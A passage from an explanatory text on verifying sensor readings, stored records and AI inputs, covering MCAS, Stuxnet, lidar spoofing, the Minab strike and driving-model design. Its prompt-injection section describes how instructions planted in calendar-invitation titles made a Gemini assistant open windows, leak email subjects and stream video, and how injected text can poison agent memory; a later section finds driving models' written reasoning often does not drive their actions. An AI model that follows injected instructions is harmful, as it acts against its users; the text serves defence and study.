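Few processes are as simple as the tank, so many plants instead train a model to predict normal readings. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of its normal training data. On later recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, four flagged 78 to 80 percent of normal operation. The fifth, which derives rules about the process from normal data, flagged 1.3 percent. The measurements do not show what had changed in the plant.

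The detectors correctly flagged that the readings no longer matched their training data, a warning an operator would want before trusting a model in unfamiliar conditions. But they could not distinguish an unfamiliar state from a dangerous one, and operators can't use an alarm that sounds for most of the day.

Updating the detectors' definition of normal helped in only four of the fifteen combinations of detector and dataset that Shi and colleagues examined. In the other eleven, it made the detectors worse at separating attacks from normal operation. If an attack lasts long enough, an update can cause the detector to treat it as normal.

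Updating worked better when it was limited to recordings that a preliminary screen selected. The average score for telling attacks from normal operation rose from 0.751 with no updates to 0.809, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the screen used each complete recording, which a running plant would not have. On a separate set of short batch processes, the screen selected 17 recordings for updating, and scores improved on only 5 of them.

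### The alarm load

Even a check that works as intended can produce more alarms than operators can investigate. A check that runs every minute runs 525,600 times a year, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces about 526 false alarms. If the sensor has one real fault that year and the check catches it, 526 of the 527 alarms are false. A plant with fifty such sensors would have about 72 false alarms a day, and operators may stop investigating them.

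This happens because real faults are rare, so a better detection rate would barely change the proportion. The waterworks could instead require two alarms in a row, which would delay its response by a minute. If the false alarms were independent, their number would fall from 526 a year to about one every two years. In practice, false alarms cluster because a storm that upsets one reading also upsets the next, so the improvement would be smaller.

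The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each one triggers. The waterworks can tolerate 526 a year if each only adds a line to a log, but it could hardly shut off the town's water that often.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show what happens when an automatic system acts on a reading that none of these checks has tested. The system, MCAS, was conventional software, not AI. When the 737 MAX's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A vane on the side of the fuselage measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

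KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the first crash back to a repair. The left sensor on a Lion Air aircraft had been unreliable in the cold, though it worked normally on low-altitude flights. An engineer replaced it, but the replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees. A proper installation test should have caught the error, but the investigators could not establish that the engineer had successfully completed one.

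On 29 October 2018 the two sensors differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off run. The flight recorder stored the difference, but the cockpit did not display it. The alert for sensor disagreement worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional indicator. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Each time a pilot corrected it with the electric trim switch, the system reset and could push again five seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

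The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault and survived by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. It took them about 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to find that remedy. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

Boeing had allowed a single sensor because it classed an unintended activation as "major", a category below "hazardous". It assumed that pilots would quickly correct the trim. KNKT found that the simulator tests behind this classification had moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, the original limit. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, enough for two uncorrected activations to drive the stabilizer to its full nose-down position, and never simulated repeated activations. Sensor errors were rare, but a single one could be dangerous. Boeing counted 25 false stall warnings, most of them from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million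 flight hours on 737s.

In the second crash, by contrast, the left sensor gave normal values until just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 lifted off on 10 March 2019, according to the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by EAIB, Ethiopia's accident investigators. Its reading then jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3. Repeated nose-down commands followed, and all 157 people on board died. The French investigation bureau, BEA (2023), agreed about MCAS's role but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated.

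A range or rate limit could have rejected the second aircraft's reading. The first aircraft's constant error might have passed both limits, so detecting it required comparing the reading with the other vane's. Boeing's revised software makes that comparison and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the two values differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The FAA says the threshold allows for the sensors' normal tolerances and for differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft.

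Two sensors are enough here because the aircraft can finish its flight without MCAS, so the software does not have to identify the correct one if they disagree. When they agree, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous output. This smooths small oscillations, but an error common to both sensors would still affect the output.

### False readings on the operators' screens

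A comparison also fails if both values pass through equipment that an attacker controls. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found that one of its two attack routines raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The routine recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and the alarm software both showed normal operation.

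The other routine changed the speed of the rotors. It suspended the legitimate control program, so the last normal speed stayed in the controller's memory, and any screen would have displayed that value. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen value would have looked right. Contrary to many accounts, this routine did not replay any data. Langner thought that staff might have heard 164 machines slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the amount of damage it did is uncertain.

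A range limit, a vote or a residual test would have been no more reliable than the screens if it had read the same falsified values. An independent check at the waterworks would be a chlorine meter with its own wiring and display, or a person testing the water with a kit.

### Deceiving vehicles and robots

An attacker can also mislead a sensor from outside, without tampering with the computers. Most recent experiments of this kind involve lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many self-driving systems use lidar to work out where they are.

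*SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested laser interference on real ground vehicles. The interference caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical traffic lane, in all three localisation programs tested. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) used a rig resembling a small robot, with a lidar and an inertial sensor that measures the rig's motion. Nearly 100 percent of the real-world attacks succeeded against three localisation programs, at least one of which combines data from both sensors. The researchers recorded the data and compared the calculated path with one from a run without interference. The result shows that a robot would have miscalculated its position, but not what it would have done next.

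Other work tests the vehicle's behaviour only in simulation. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors, without electronics, to make objects appear or disappear in lidar data. Physical experiments confirmed the optical effect, and a driving simulator showed that the false objects caused hazardous manoeuvres. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied eight attacks on cameras and three on radar to recordings of real drives. Recordings are good for comparing many attacks on equal terms, but they cannot respond when the car brakes.

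Whether false sensor data causes a crash depends on the rest of the pipeline. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes one sequence in which false lidar data hides an obstacle, the planner steers as if the road were clear, and the car hits the obstacle. This requires the attacker to keep up the false data at close range, and the vehicle to give lidar more weight than its other sensors.

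That last condition helps explain why combining sensor types has a mixed record. Fooling a camera and a lidar at once is harder in principle, but if the software relies mostly on the lidar, an attacker only has to fool the lidar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that combining sensors can make perception more accurate and robust but adds weak points where the software aligns and merges the data. It describes a 2021 experiment in which specially shaped 3D-printed objects fooled camera and lidar together, and a 2022 lidar attack that defeated all eight perception programs tested, some of which also used cameras.

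Checks on satellite positioning can also be fooled. A vehicle can detect a crude false signal by comparing its satellite position with its own measured motion. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that a false route can pass this test if it matches the vehicle's real movements and the layout of the roads. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) reports defeating a drone's motion-sensor check, although the attack assumed a device was attached to the drone.

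Combining sensors is still worthwhile against ordinary faults, which are not coordinated across sensors. Against deception, it helps most when the second source measures something the attacker cannot easily predict or imitate. One check proposed in the satellite-positioning study is whether the turn or stop implied by the satellite signal matches what the vehicle's cameras show. This could expose a false route that follows real roads but puts the car at a junction that is absent from the camera images.

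## Checking what the model reads from stored data

An engineer at the waterworks can check a chlorine reading by testing the water in the tank, but most stored records can't be checked as easily. If a crew removed a valve last year and the database still lists it, the entry looks the same as it did when it was correct, and software that uses the entry will plan repairs as if the valve were still there.

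### Four routes from storage to the model

Training data shapes the model before it is deployed. Once running, the model can query a database for single facts, such as the diameter of a pipe. LLMs also often use retrieval, in which a search program finds the passages most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Some agents also keep a memory of notes that they write in one session and read in later ones.

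| Route | Who can alter it | How long an error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The supplier, and anyone whose data the supplier collects | Until the supplier retrains or replaces the model |
| Database | Staff and programs with write access | Until someone corrects the entry |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add a file or send a message to the collection | As long as the document stays there, though it acts only when a search returns it |
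| Memory | The model, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Until someone deletes the note |

A corrected database entry takes effect at the next query, but correcting a training file does not change a model that has already learned from it. Deleting a bad memory takes seconds, but someone has to find it first, and often no one is assigned to look for it.

### Outdated records

Many errors in these stores are entries that were correct when someone made them and became wrong only because circumstances later changed.

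On average, the share of records that are out of date is about half the yearly rate of change multiplied by the years between rechecks. Suppose 2 percent of the waterworks' records on pipes, valves and customers go out of date each year, and staff recheck each record every three years. A record is correct just after its recheck, and its chance of being wrong then rises by about 2 percentage points a year, reaching 6 percent just before the next recheck. The average over the cycle is 3 percent.

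If 3 percent of records are wrong and software takes 500 automated actions a day, each relying on one record, about 15 of those actions rely on a wrong record. If each action relies on four records, the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 percent, which affects about 57 actions a day.

Rechecking every record once a year would cut the 15 errors to 5 but take three times the work. The waterworks could instead leave most records on the three-year cycle and, every three months, recheck the tenth that govern dangerous actions. That would take about twice the original work and bring the error rate in that tenth down to 0.25 percent.

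The calculation assumes that a recheck leads to a correction. In the best-known recent case of an outdated record, it apparently did not.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. Attacking forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help staff process possible targets.

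The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by 26 November 2026. Most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to news organisations.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019 a US analyst recorded these changes in a system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated that database.

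The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. According to the sources, officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", and this contributed directly to the strike.

The role of AI is in dispute. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites a Bloomberg report in which officials said that some US Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed a shorter period for finalising targets and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. The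 New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the strike by itself. The head of Central Command has said that people still made the final decision on what to attack.

Palantir and its critics could both be right. Software that passes on a wrong record unchanged has not malfunctioned, but people who believe it checks the records will check them less themselves. After the attack came to light, Palantir built tools to review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies. That suggests such a check was feasible, though it would have caught the 2019 note only if the software could read the system where it was stored.

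The two press accounts are harder to reconcile. CNN reported that people overrode the alerts, while Bloomberg reported that people waited for alerts that never came. The reports may concern different software, or different kinds of alerts, one about a record's age and the other about contradictions between records. Outsiders cannot tell without the Pentagon's findings.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as in itself a failure to take all feasible precautions, which places the responsibility on the military whatever the software did. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

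### When outputs come back as evidence

A model's outputs often end up in the data stores that it or another model reads. For example, the waterworks trains a new dosing model on the old one's log. Copying makes this worse because each copy looks like separate evidence.

Suppose a model judges that a pipe contains no lead, and such judgements are right 90 percent of the time. The model writes its judgement into the database, one program copies it into a maintenance plan, and another copies it into a report. A later model reads three records that agree. All three come from one judgement, so if lead and no lead were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the pipe contains no lead are 9 to 1. If the records had come from three independent sources, each right 90 percent of the time, the odds would be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1.

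Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells a CNN report, describes an incident in the US military in the spring of 2026. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, with aircraft already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found out how the analyst had made it.

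In this case, people took the stored output as evidence, and as far as is known, no other model did. The second use of AI only reformatted the finding, but that removed the clearest sign of where it came from. If the report had also gone into a collection that other chatbots search, they would have retrieved it alongside reports that analysts had based on direct observation.

### When stored text becomes a command

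Prompt injection occurs when a model treats something in the text or images in the material it reads as instructions. Such text can give the model a new task, whereas a false number in a database can only mislead it.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces prompt injection to the way LLMs take in text. The operator's instructions and the retrieved documents reach the model as one continuous sequence, and the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but an ordinary LLM has no equivalent separation.

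Suppose the waterworks uses an office agent to summarise suppliers' emails and draft maintenance orders. Anyone who knows the email address can then send the agent text to read. If an email contains an instruction to order a valve closed, the agent may summarise the instruction or follow it, and which it does can vary between runs.

### The calendar-invitation study

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that this kind of attack can reach physical devices. It studied assistants that run on Google's Gemini models and can read a user's email and calendar, open apps on a phone and control household equipment. It assumed that the attacker has no special access but knows the victim's email address and can send an invitation. All the experiments used the researchers' own accounts.

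The assistant had a safeguard against this. A central model planned the work and called on specialised agents, one for the calendar and another for the home, and no specialised agent could start another. But the calendar agent had to report event titles to the central model. The researchers put their instructions, including one to wait, in the title of an invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the title to the central model. When the user then said something as ordinary as "thanks", the central model called the home agent, which opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

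These were three of 14 attack scenarios. Others deleted calendar events, sent the subject lines of emails to an outside server and streamed video of the user. Two scenarios rested partly on argument. For false information planted in the assistant's long-term memory, the researchers relied on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they reasoned that a self-spreading version was possible but did not build one. They rated 73 percent of the threats as high to critical risk, using a scale they had adapted from a car cybersecurity standard and their own judgements of harm and difficulty. The filmed demonstrations show that an attack can work but provide little evidence of how often it would.

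The researchers informed Google in February 2025. In its statement for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the devices responding. Google also said it had prioritized fixing the problems and had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers to detect injected instructions. It deployed these defenses before the paper came out and tested them internally.

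The fixes did not end the problem. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes another calendar invitation attack, found by the security company Miggo, that could expose private meeting details. It did not involve household devices, and Google has since dealt with it. In a later post on its office software, Google wrote that indirect prompt injection, which arrives in outside material, is not a technical problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

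### Poisoned documents and memories

An injected instruction in a stored document can act again in later conversations, unlike one that reaches only the current conversation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies the calendar attack as persistent in this sense, because the instruction can take effect whenever the user asks about events, though it does not always do so.

A poisoned document that is rarely retrieved is still a risk over many queries. If it turns up in one query in ten, the chance that it turns up at least once in 50 independent queries is over 99 percent. Most test queries won't retrieve it, so an engineer who tries only a few may conclude that the collection is clean.

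If an injected instruction makes an assistant save a false fact or a standing order to its long-term memory, the effect continues in later sessions without the assistant retrieving the original text again, even if the user has deleted the email that contained it. Nassi and colleagues treat such an attack as two steps, in which outside text first takes over a conversation and the conversation then alters the memory. A defender who misses the first step can therefore still block the second.

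### Which combinations are dangerous

Willison gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Software makers have usually fixed reported cases by blocking the route through which data could leave, but a user who connects tools from several makers can unknowingly reopen it. Loading an image from a web address can be enough to send data out.

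He distrusts products that claim to detect 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each attempt, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded messages has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through.

Willison's three conditions concern data theft, so they do not fully cover a pipeline that controls equipment. An attacker who wants a window open does not need to extract any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on these conditions and widens two of them. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it can process untrustworthy inputs (A), it can access sensitive systems or private data (B), and it can change something or communicate externally (C). If a task needs all three, the agent's actions should require a person's approval or another reliable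 check.

The result depends on what the designer counts as sensitive. Suppose an agent at the waterworks reads emailed reports from the river authority and adjusts the chlorine setpoint. The agent has all three properties, because the pump controller is a sensitive system. A designer who counts only customer records as sensitive would find two and let the agent run unattended. The waterworks could remove A by taking the authority's measurements through a form that accepts only numbers, or restrict C by having an operator confirm each change.

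Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user confirms a request without reading it. The rule also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as an agent acting on a trusted record that is three years out of date.

### Defences and their costs

Several of these failures would have been easier to catch if each record had carried its origin and age. The store itself should add this information, because a contributor could falsify it. Software can then ignore copies when it counts sources, mark a model's conclusions as conclusions, and keep text from outsiders away from agents that control equipment. Meta suggests a filter that admits data according to who wrote it, to keep outsiders' text away from an agent that writes and runs code inside a company. The filter will sometimes block useful material, so Meta also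 suggests having people review what it has wrongly excluded. It can let in bad material too, for example when a trusted employee pastes an outsider's text into a file.

A record's age can trigger either a warning or a refusal to act. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings before Minab failed because people in a hurry could ignore them. A refusal is harder to ignore, but it delays more work. Suppose the waterworks' software refuses to act on any record last checked more than three years ago, and staff have fallen behind, rechecking each record after 38 months instead of 36. At any time, about 2 records in 38 are overdue, so about 26 of the 500 daily actions have to wait for a person, more than the 15 that would have relied on a wrong record. The waterworks might reserve refusals for actions that could hurt someone and use warnings for the rest.

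Separate permissions to read and to write limit who can introduce an error. The dosing model needs to read the laboratory's results, but its account should not be able to change them. Its own outputs can go into a separate log, from which an engineer chooses what to use in training, though this takes staff time. For assistants with a memory, Nassi and colleagues propose blocking changes to the memory once the assistant has used a tool that brings in outside data. This makes the assistant less convenient, since it could not remember a new delivery address from a supplier's email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

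One-way transfer protects the plant from whatever happens in outside data stores and models. A device called a data diode lets readings leave the plant's network but physically cannot carry anything back, typically because the plant's side has only a light transmitter and the outside has only a receiver. An attacker who takes over the supplier's cloud therefore cannot reach the pump through the diode.

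Because there is no return path, the receiver also cannot request a lost reading again, so the sender has to transmit everything more than once or accept gaps. Closed-loop control from outside is impossible. Software updates need another way in, and a technician's USB drive may carry in the malware that the diode was meant to keep out. The diode also does not prevent bad advice, because a model outside the plant can still read a poisoned document and recommend a dangerous dose, which an operator may then type in by hand.

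An agent that must both read outside text and act needs a different kind of protection. Nassi and colleagues suggest running each request twice, with and without the outside material, and asking the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. This roughly doubles the computing. It would also interrupt many legitimate requests, because people often have an agent read a message so that it can act on the contents. The researchers rescored the attacks on the same scale, without testing the defences, and estimated that a combination of measures, including this one, would make every class of attack unlikely and reduce the gravest risks to medium.

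A stricter approach prevents untrusted text from choosing actions at all. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets the steps in advance. The second reads the untrusted material and returns the information the program needs, but it cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against rules about how that data may be used.

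Suppose an operator asks an agent to find the cloudiness of the river water in the authority's latest report and enter it in the shift log. The first model writes a program that fetches the report, extracts one number and writes it in the log. If the report contains a hidden instruction to stop the pump, the second model may be deceived by it, but that model has no access to the pump and the program has no step that uses it. The attacker can at most supply a false number. The separation does not prevent this, so the software still needs the range limits and comparisons that it would apply to a sensor.

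The design is less useful when the next step depends on the text. An operator might ask the agent to read the authority's report and carry out the precautions it recommends. The first model cannot plan those precautions without seeing the report, which can then influence the plan. For such a request, the waterworks would have to require an operator to approve each action, or leave the job to its staff.

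## Choosing how much of the pipeline one model should learn

CaMeL makes an agent safer by dividing its work between two models and running readable software between them. Designers of self-driving cars make the same choice on a larger scale when they decide how many separate parts to build and how much to leave to a single network.

In a modular design, one part detects objects in the sensor data, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path (often called a trajectory). A controller then turns the path into steering and braking. In a learned end-to-end design, one network goes directly from sensor data to a path or to steering commands. Engineers train it mostly on examples of driving and don't specify the steps in between.

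### What a person can read at each boundary

Suppose a modular car passes too close to a cyclist. An investigator can look at what each part handed to the next:

| Boundary | What passes across it | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to prediction | Objects, with their type, position and speed | Whether the car registered the cyclist |
| Prediction to planning | Expected movement of each object | Whether it expected her to turn |
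| Planning to control | The car's intended path | Whether the plan left her enough room |
| Control to actuators | Steering and braking commands | Whether the car followed the plan |

Each boundary is an inspection point, and engineers can make it an intervention point by adding a check that rejects bad values. An end-to-end network has only the boundaries in the last row or two. Engineers can still record the numbers inside the network, but those numbers have no labels, such as "cyclist", to show what they represent.

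The waterworks has the same choice. A two-part dosing system could first estimate how much chlorine the dirt in the river water will use up, say 1.2 mg/L, and then add the 2 mg/L that should remain, giving a dose of 3.2 mg/L. If the laboratory finds that the dirt uses up only 0.4 mg/L, the operator knows that the error is in the estimate and not in the addition. A single network would output only the final dose, so the operator would have no separate estimate to check against the laboratory result.

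### The case for each design

Engineers can test a module by itself, for instance by running the detector on thousands of labelled images. They can replace the detector without retraining the planner if the new one reports objects in the same way. After a crash, they can look for the first wrong output and repair the part that produced it. Parts can pass their own tests and still fail together, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander, so separate tests do not replace a test of the whole car.

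The main drawback of modules is that information is lost at each boundary between them. Suppose a detector reports only objects it rates at least 50 percent likely to be real. If it rates a shape between two parked cars 40 percent likely to be a child, it reports nothing, and the planner does not slow the car. A careful driver would slow down for a much smaller chance. Engineers could pass the 40 percent along, but they would still have to foresee every other detail that might matter, such as a glance or a hand signal. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls these interfaces brittle and describes end-to-end driving as a response to them.

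Joint training can remove such losses. It adjusts the whole network to reduce the error in the final path, so the early layers learn to keep whatever helps the later ones, including faint evidence of a child. But because no layer does only detection, an engineer who sees a bad path can't easily tell where in the network the error arose.

A network can also drive well by relying on the wrong cues. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from KE:SAI, which publishes open driving models, names the "copycat problem" as a key difficulty in training them. A copycat network learns to continue the car's recent motion, because in recordings of human driving the next second usually resembles the last one. When the car is standing at a red light, this network's output looks the same as that of a network responding to the light.

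### Do errors multiply along the chain?

People who favour a single network often argue that errors accumulate from part to part. If five parts each succeed 99 percent of the time, independently of one another, all five succeed 95.1 percent of the time (0.99⁵).

Real parts don't fail independently, since rain or darkness can affect all of them at once. A shared cause made things worse for the three chlorine probes, but it raises a chain's average success rate. The five-part chain would succeed 99 percent of the time if all its parts failed on exactly the same scenes, and 95 percent of the time if no two ever failed on the same scene. Assuming independence gives a result close to that worst case.

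But the average shows little about which scenes the failures occur in. Suppose one scene in twenty is dark and wet, and each part fails 15 percent of the time in those scenes. For its overall failure rate to be 1 percent, each part must fail about 0.26 percent of the time in the other scenes. If the parts fail independently within each kind of scene, the chain succeeds in 96 percent of all scenes but in 44 percent of the dark, wet ones.

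Multiplying the parts' success rates is also a poor measure of safety. It estimates the chance that every part is right, but the car can stay safe when a part makes a mistake. For example, a detector can lose a cyclist for a tenth of a second and find her again before the planner does anything dangerous. The estimate can also be too high, because a part that scored 99 percent on perfect inputs may do worse on the slightly wrong ones it receives from the part before it. A single network has to solve the same problems internally, and nobody can read off how often it fails at each. With either design, the team has to measure the whole system's success rate directly.

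### What the companies say

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end route, with networks they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, favours fewer, larger models over the many specialised modules the industry used early on. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes those modules as unmaintainable at scale, but also warns that a pure end-to-end network risks failures that nobody can explain.

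Srikanth Thirumalai, the post's author and Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios reports no figures to support this. It also points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour a company with a long head start in testing.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) claims more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure reflects Waymo's sensors, maps, operations and software together, so readers can't tell from it how much the software's architecture contributed.

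Independent comparisons are scarce. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) notes that researchers have lacked a systematic one because they evaluate different models on different data and platforms. Results can also depend on the type of test. *DriveE2E* (2025) scored five end-to-end models on how closely their paths matched recorded ones, and also had them drive in a simulator. The two tests were inconsistent on how two of the models, UniAD and VAD, compared.

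KE:SAI reports that its end-to-end model, with 68 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), outscored two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo in a driving simulator. The newer Alpamayo has about 10 billion parameters. KE:SAI trained its model in under a day on one machine with eight processors, while Nvidia trained the first Alpamayo on 80,000 hours of selected driving. KE:SAI is reporting on its own product. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the scores don't show which difference mattered. The test did not compare an end-to-end design with a modular one.

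### Designs between the extremes

Many systems called end-to-end keep some structure. The survey of planning-oriented driving describes the term as one used in several senses, and applies it to systems whose parts engineers train together around the final driving behaviour. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places UniAD, TransFuser and LAV, which researchers usually call end-to-end, close to a hybrid category because their training also includes modular-style tasks such as perception.

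Waymo's design goes further in this direction. Its parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, and engineers can train through them end to end. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a description of the road, all of which people and checking software can read. These outputs restore some of the lost inspection points, but the part that generates the path also receives the embeddings, so it may respond to something missing from the object list. A cyclist on the list may also have no effect on the path.

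A second approach pairs the learned driver with a separate checker. Waymo's cars have a validation layer, a kind of safety filter, that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it wrote in a 2025 post that the same part of its foundation model generates both the paths and signals for validating them. If the model fails to detect a cyclist, the layer could miss the cyclist too. This risk depends on how heavily the layer relies on those signals.

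A checker lets more dangerous paths through when it shares the driver's perception errors. Suppose the driver proposes 100 dangerous paths in every million, and the checker independently misses 1 percent of them. One dangerous path in a million gets through. If 5 of the 100 instead come from a perception error that the checker shares, it misses all 5 plus about 1 of the other 95, so about 6 in a million get through.

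A third approach uses vision-language-action models, which take in images, write a plan as text and then produce a movement. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, for example, write one sentence stating a decision, such as nudging right around a stopped truck, and then generate the path. The sentence seems to restore the lost boundary in a form anyone can read.

However, generating text takes time. Waymo (2026) found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own. Waymo uses a faster network for immediate reactions and a vision-language model for unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.

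Robots that can wait before moving have more options. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a system by Wu and colleagues for a robot that handles objects on a table. The system generates several possible movements, simulates the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model choose the one whose outcome fits the written plan. The plan therefore helps select the movement, which is not guaranteed in a driving model that only writes a sentence before it acts.

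### Does the written reason cause the action?

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model chooses its action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish this from functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, training a model to write about road hazards might make it a better driver even if what it writes at a given moment doesn't affect how it steers at that moment.

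The direct test of whether a model acts on its text is to change the text and watch the action. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model turns right. A related test is to change the scene. If a model's text gives a fallen tree as the reason for changing lanes, the model should stay in its lane once the tree is gone.

Foutter and colleagues show that a model's written reasoning must agree with its action to be faithful, but that agreement doesn't prove faithfulness. The model can write consistent reasoning while computing the action some other way. Similarly, a driver and a passenger who both see a red light will both expect to stop, even if the driver isn't listening to the passenger. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that some driving models produce the text and the path from shared visual features, and that the path does not explicitly depend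 on the text.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of the direct test on four models. They kept the scene fixed, edited the model's own reasoning, and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement of the path in metres.

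| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of text than on its meaning, and rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning. Rewriting its decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres, about the width of a car, which is hardly negligible on a road. Manalu and colleagues still call the coupling weak because the rewrite moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, but blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare against.

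They then compared the direction stated in each model's reasoning with the path it produced, using scenes where the unedited reasoning specified left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly less often than chance. Some of those contradictions may be artefacts, since a path that moves slightly right on a road bending left can still end on the left. That would not easily explain why the typical endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA.

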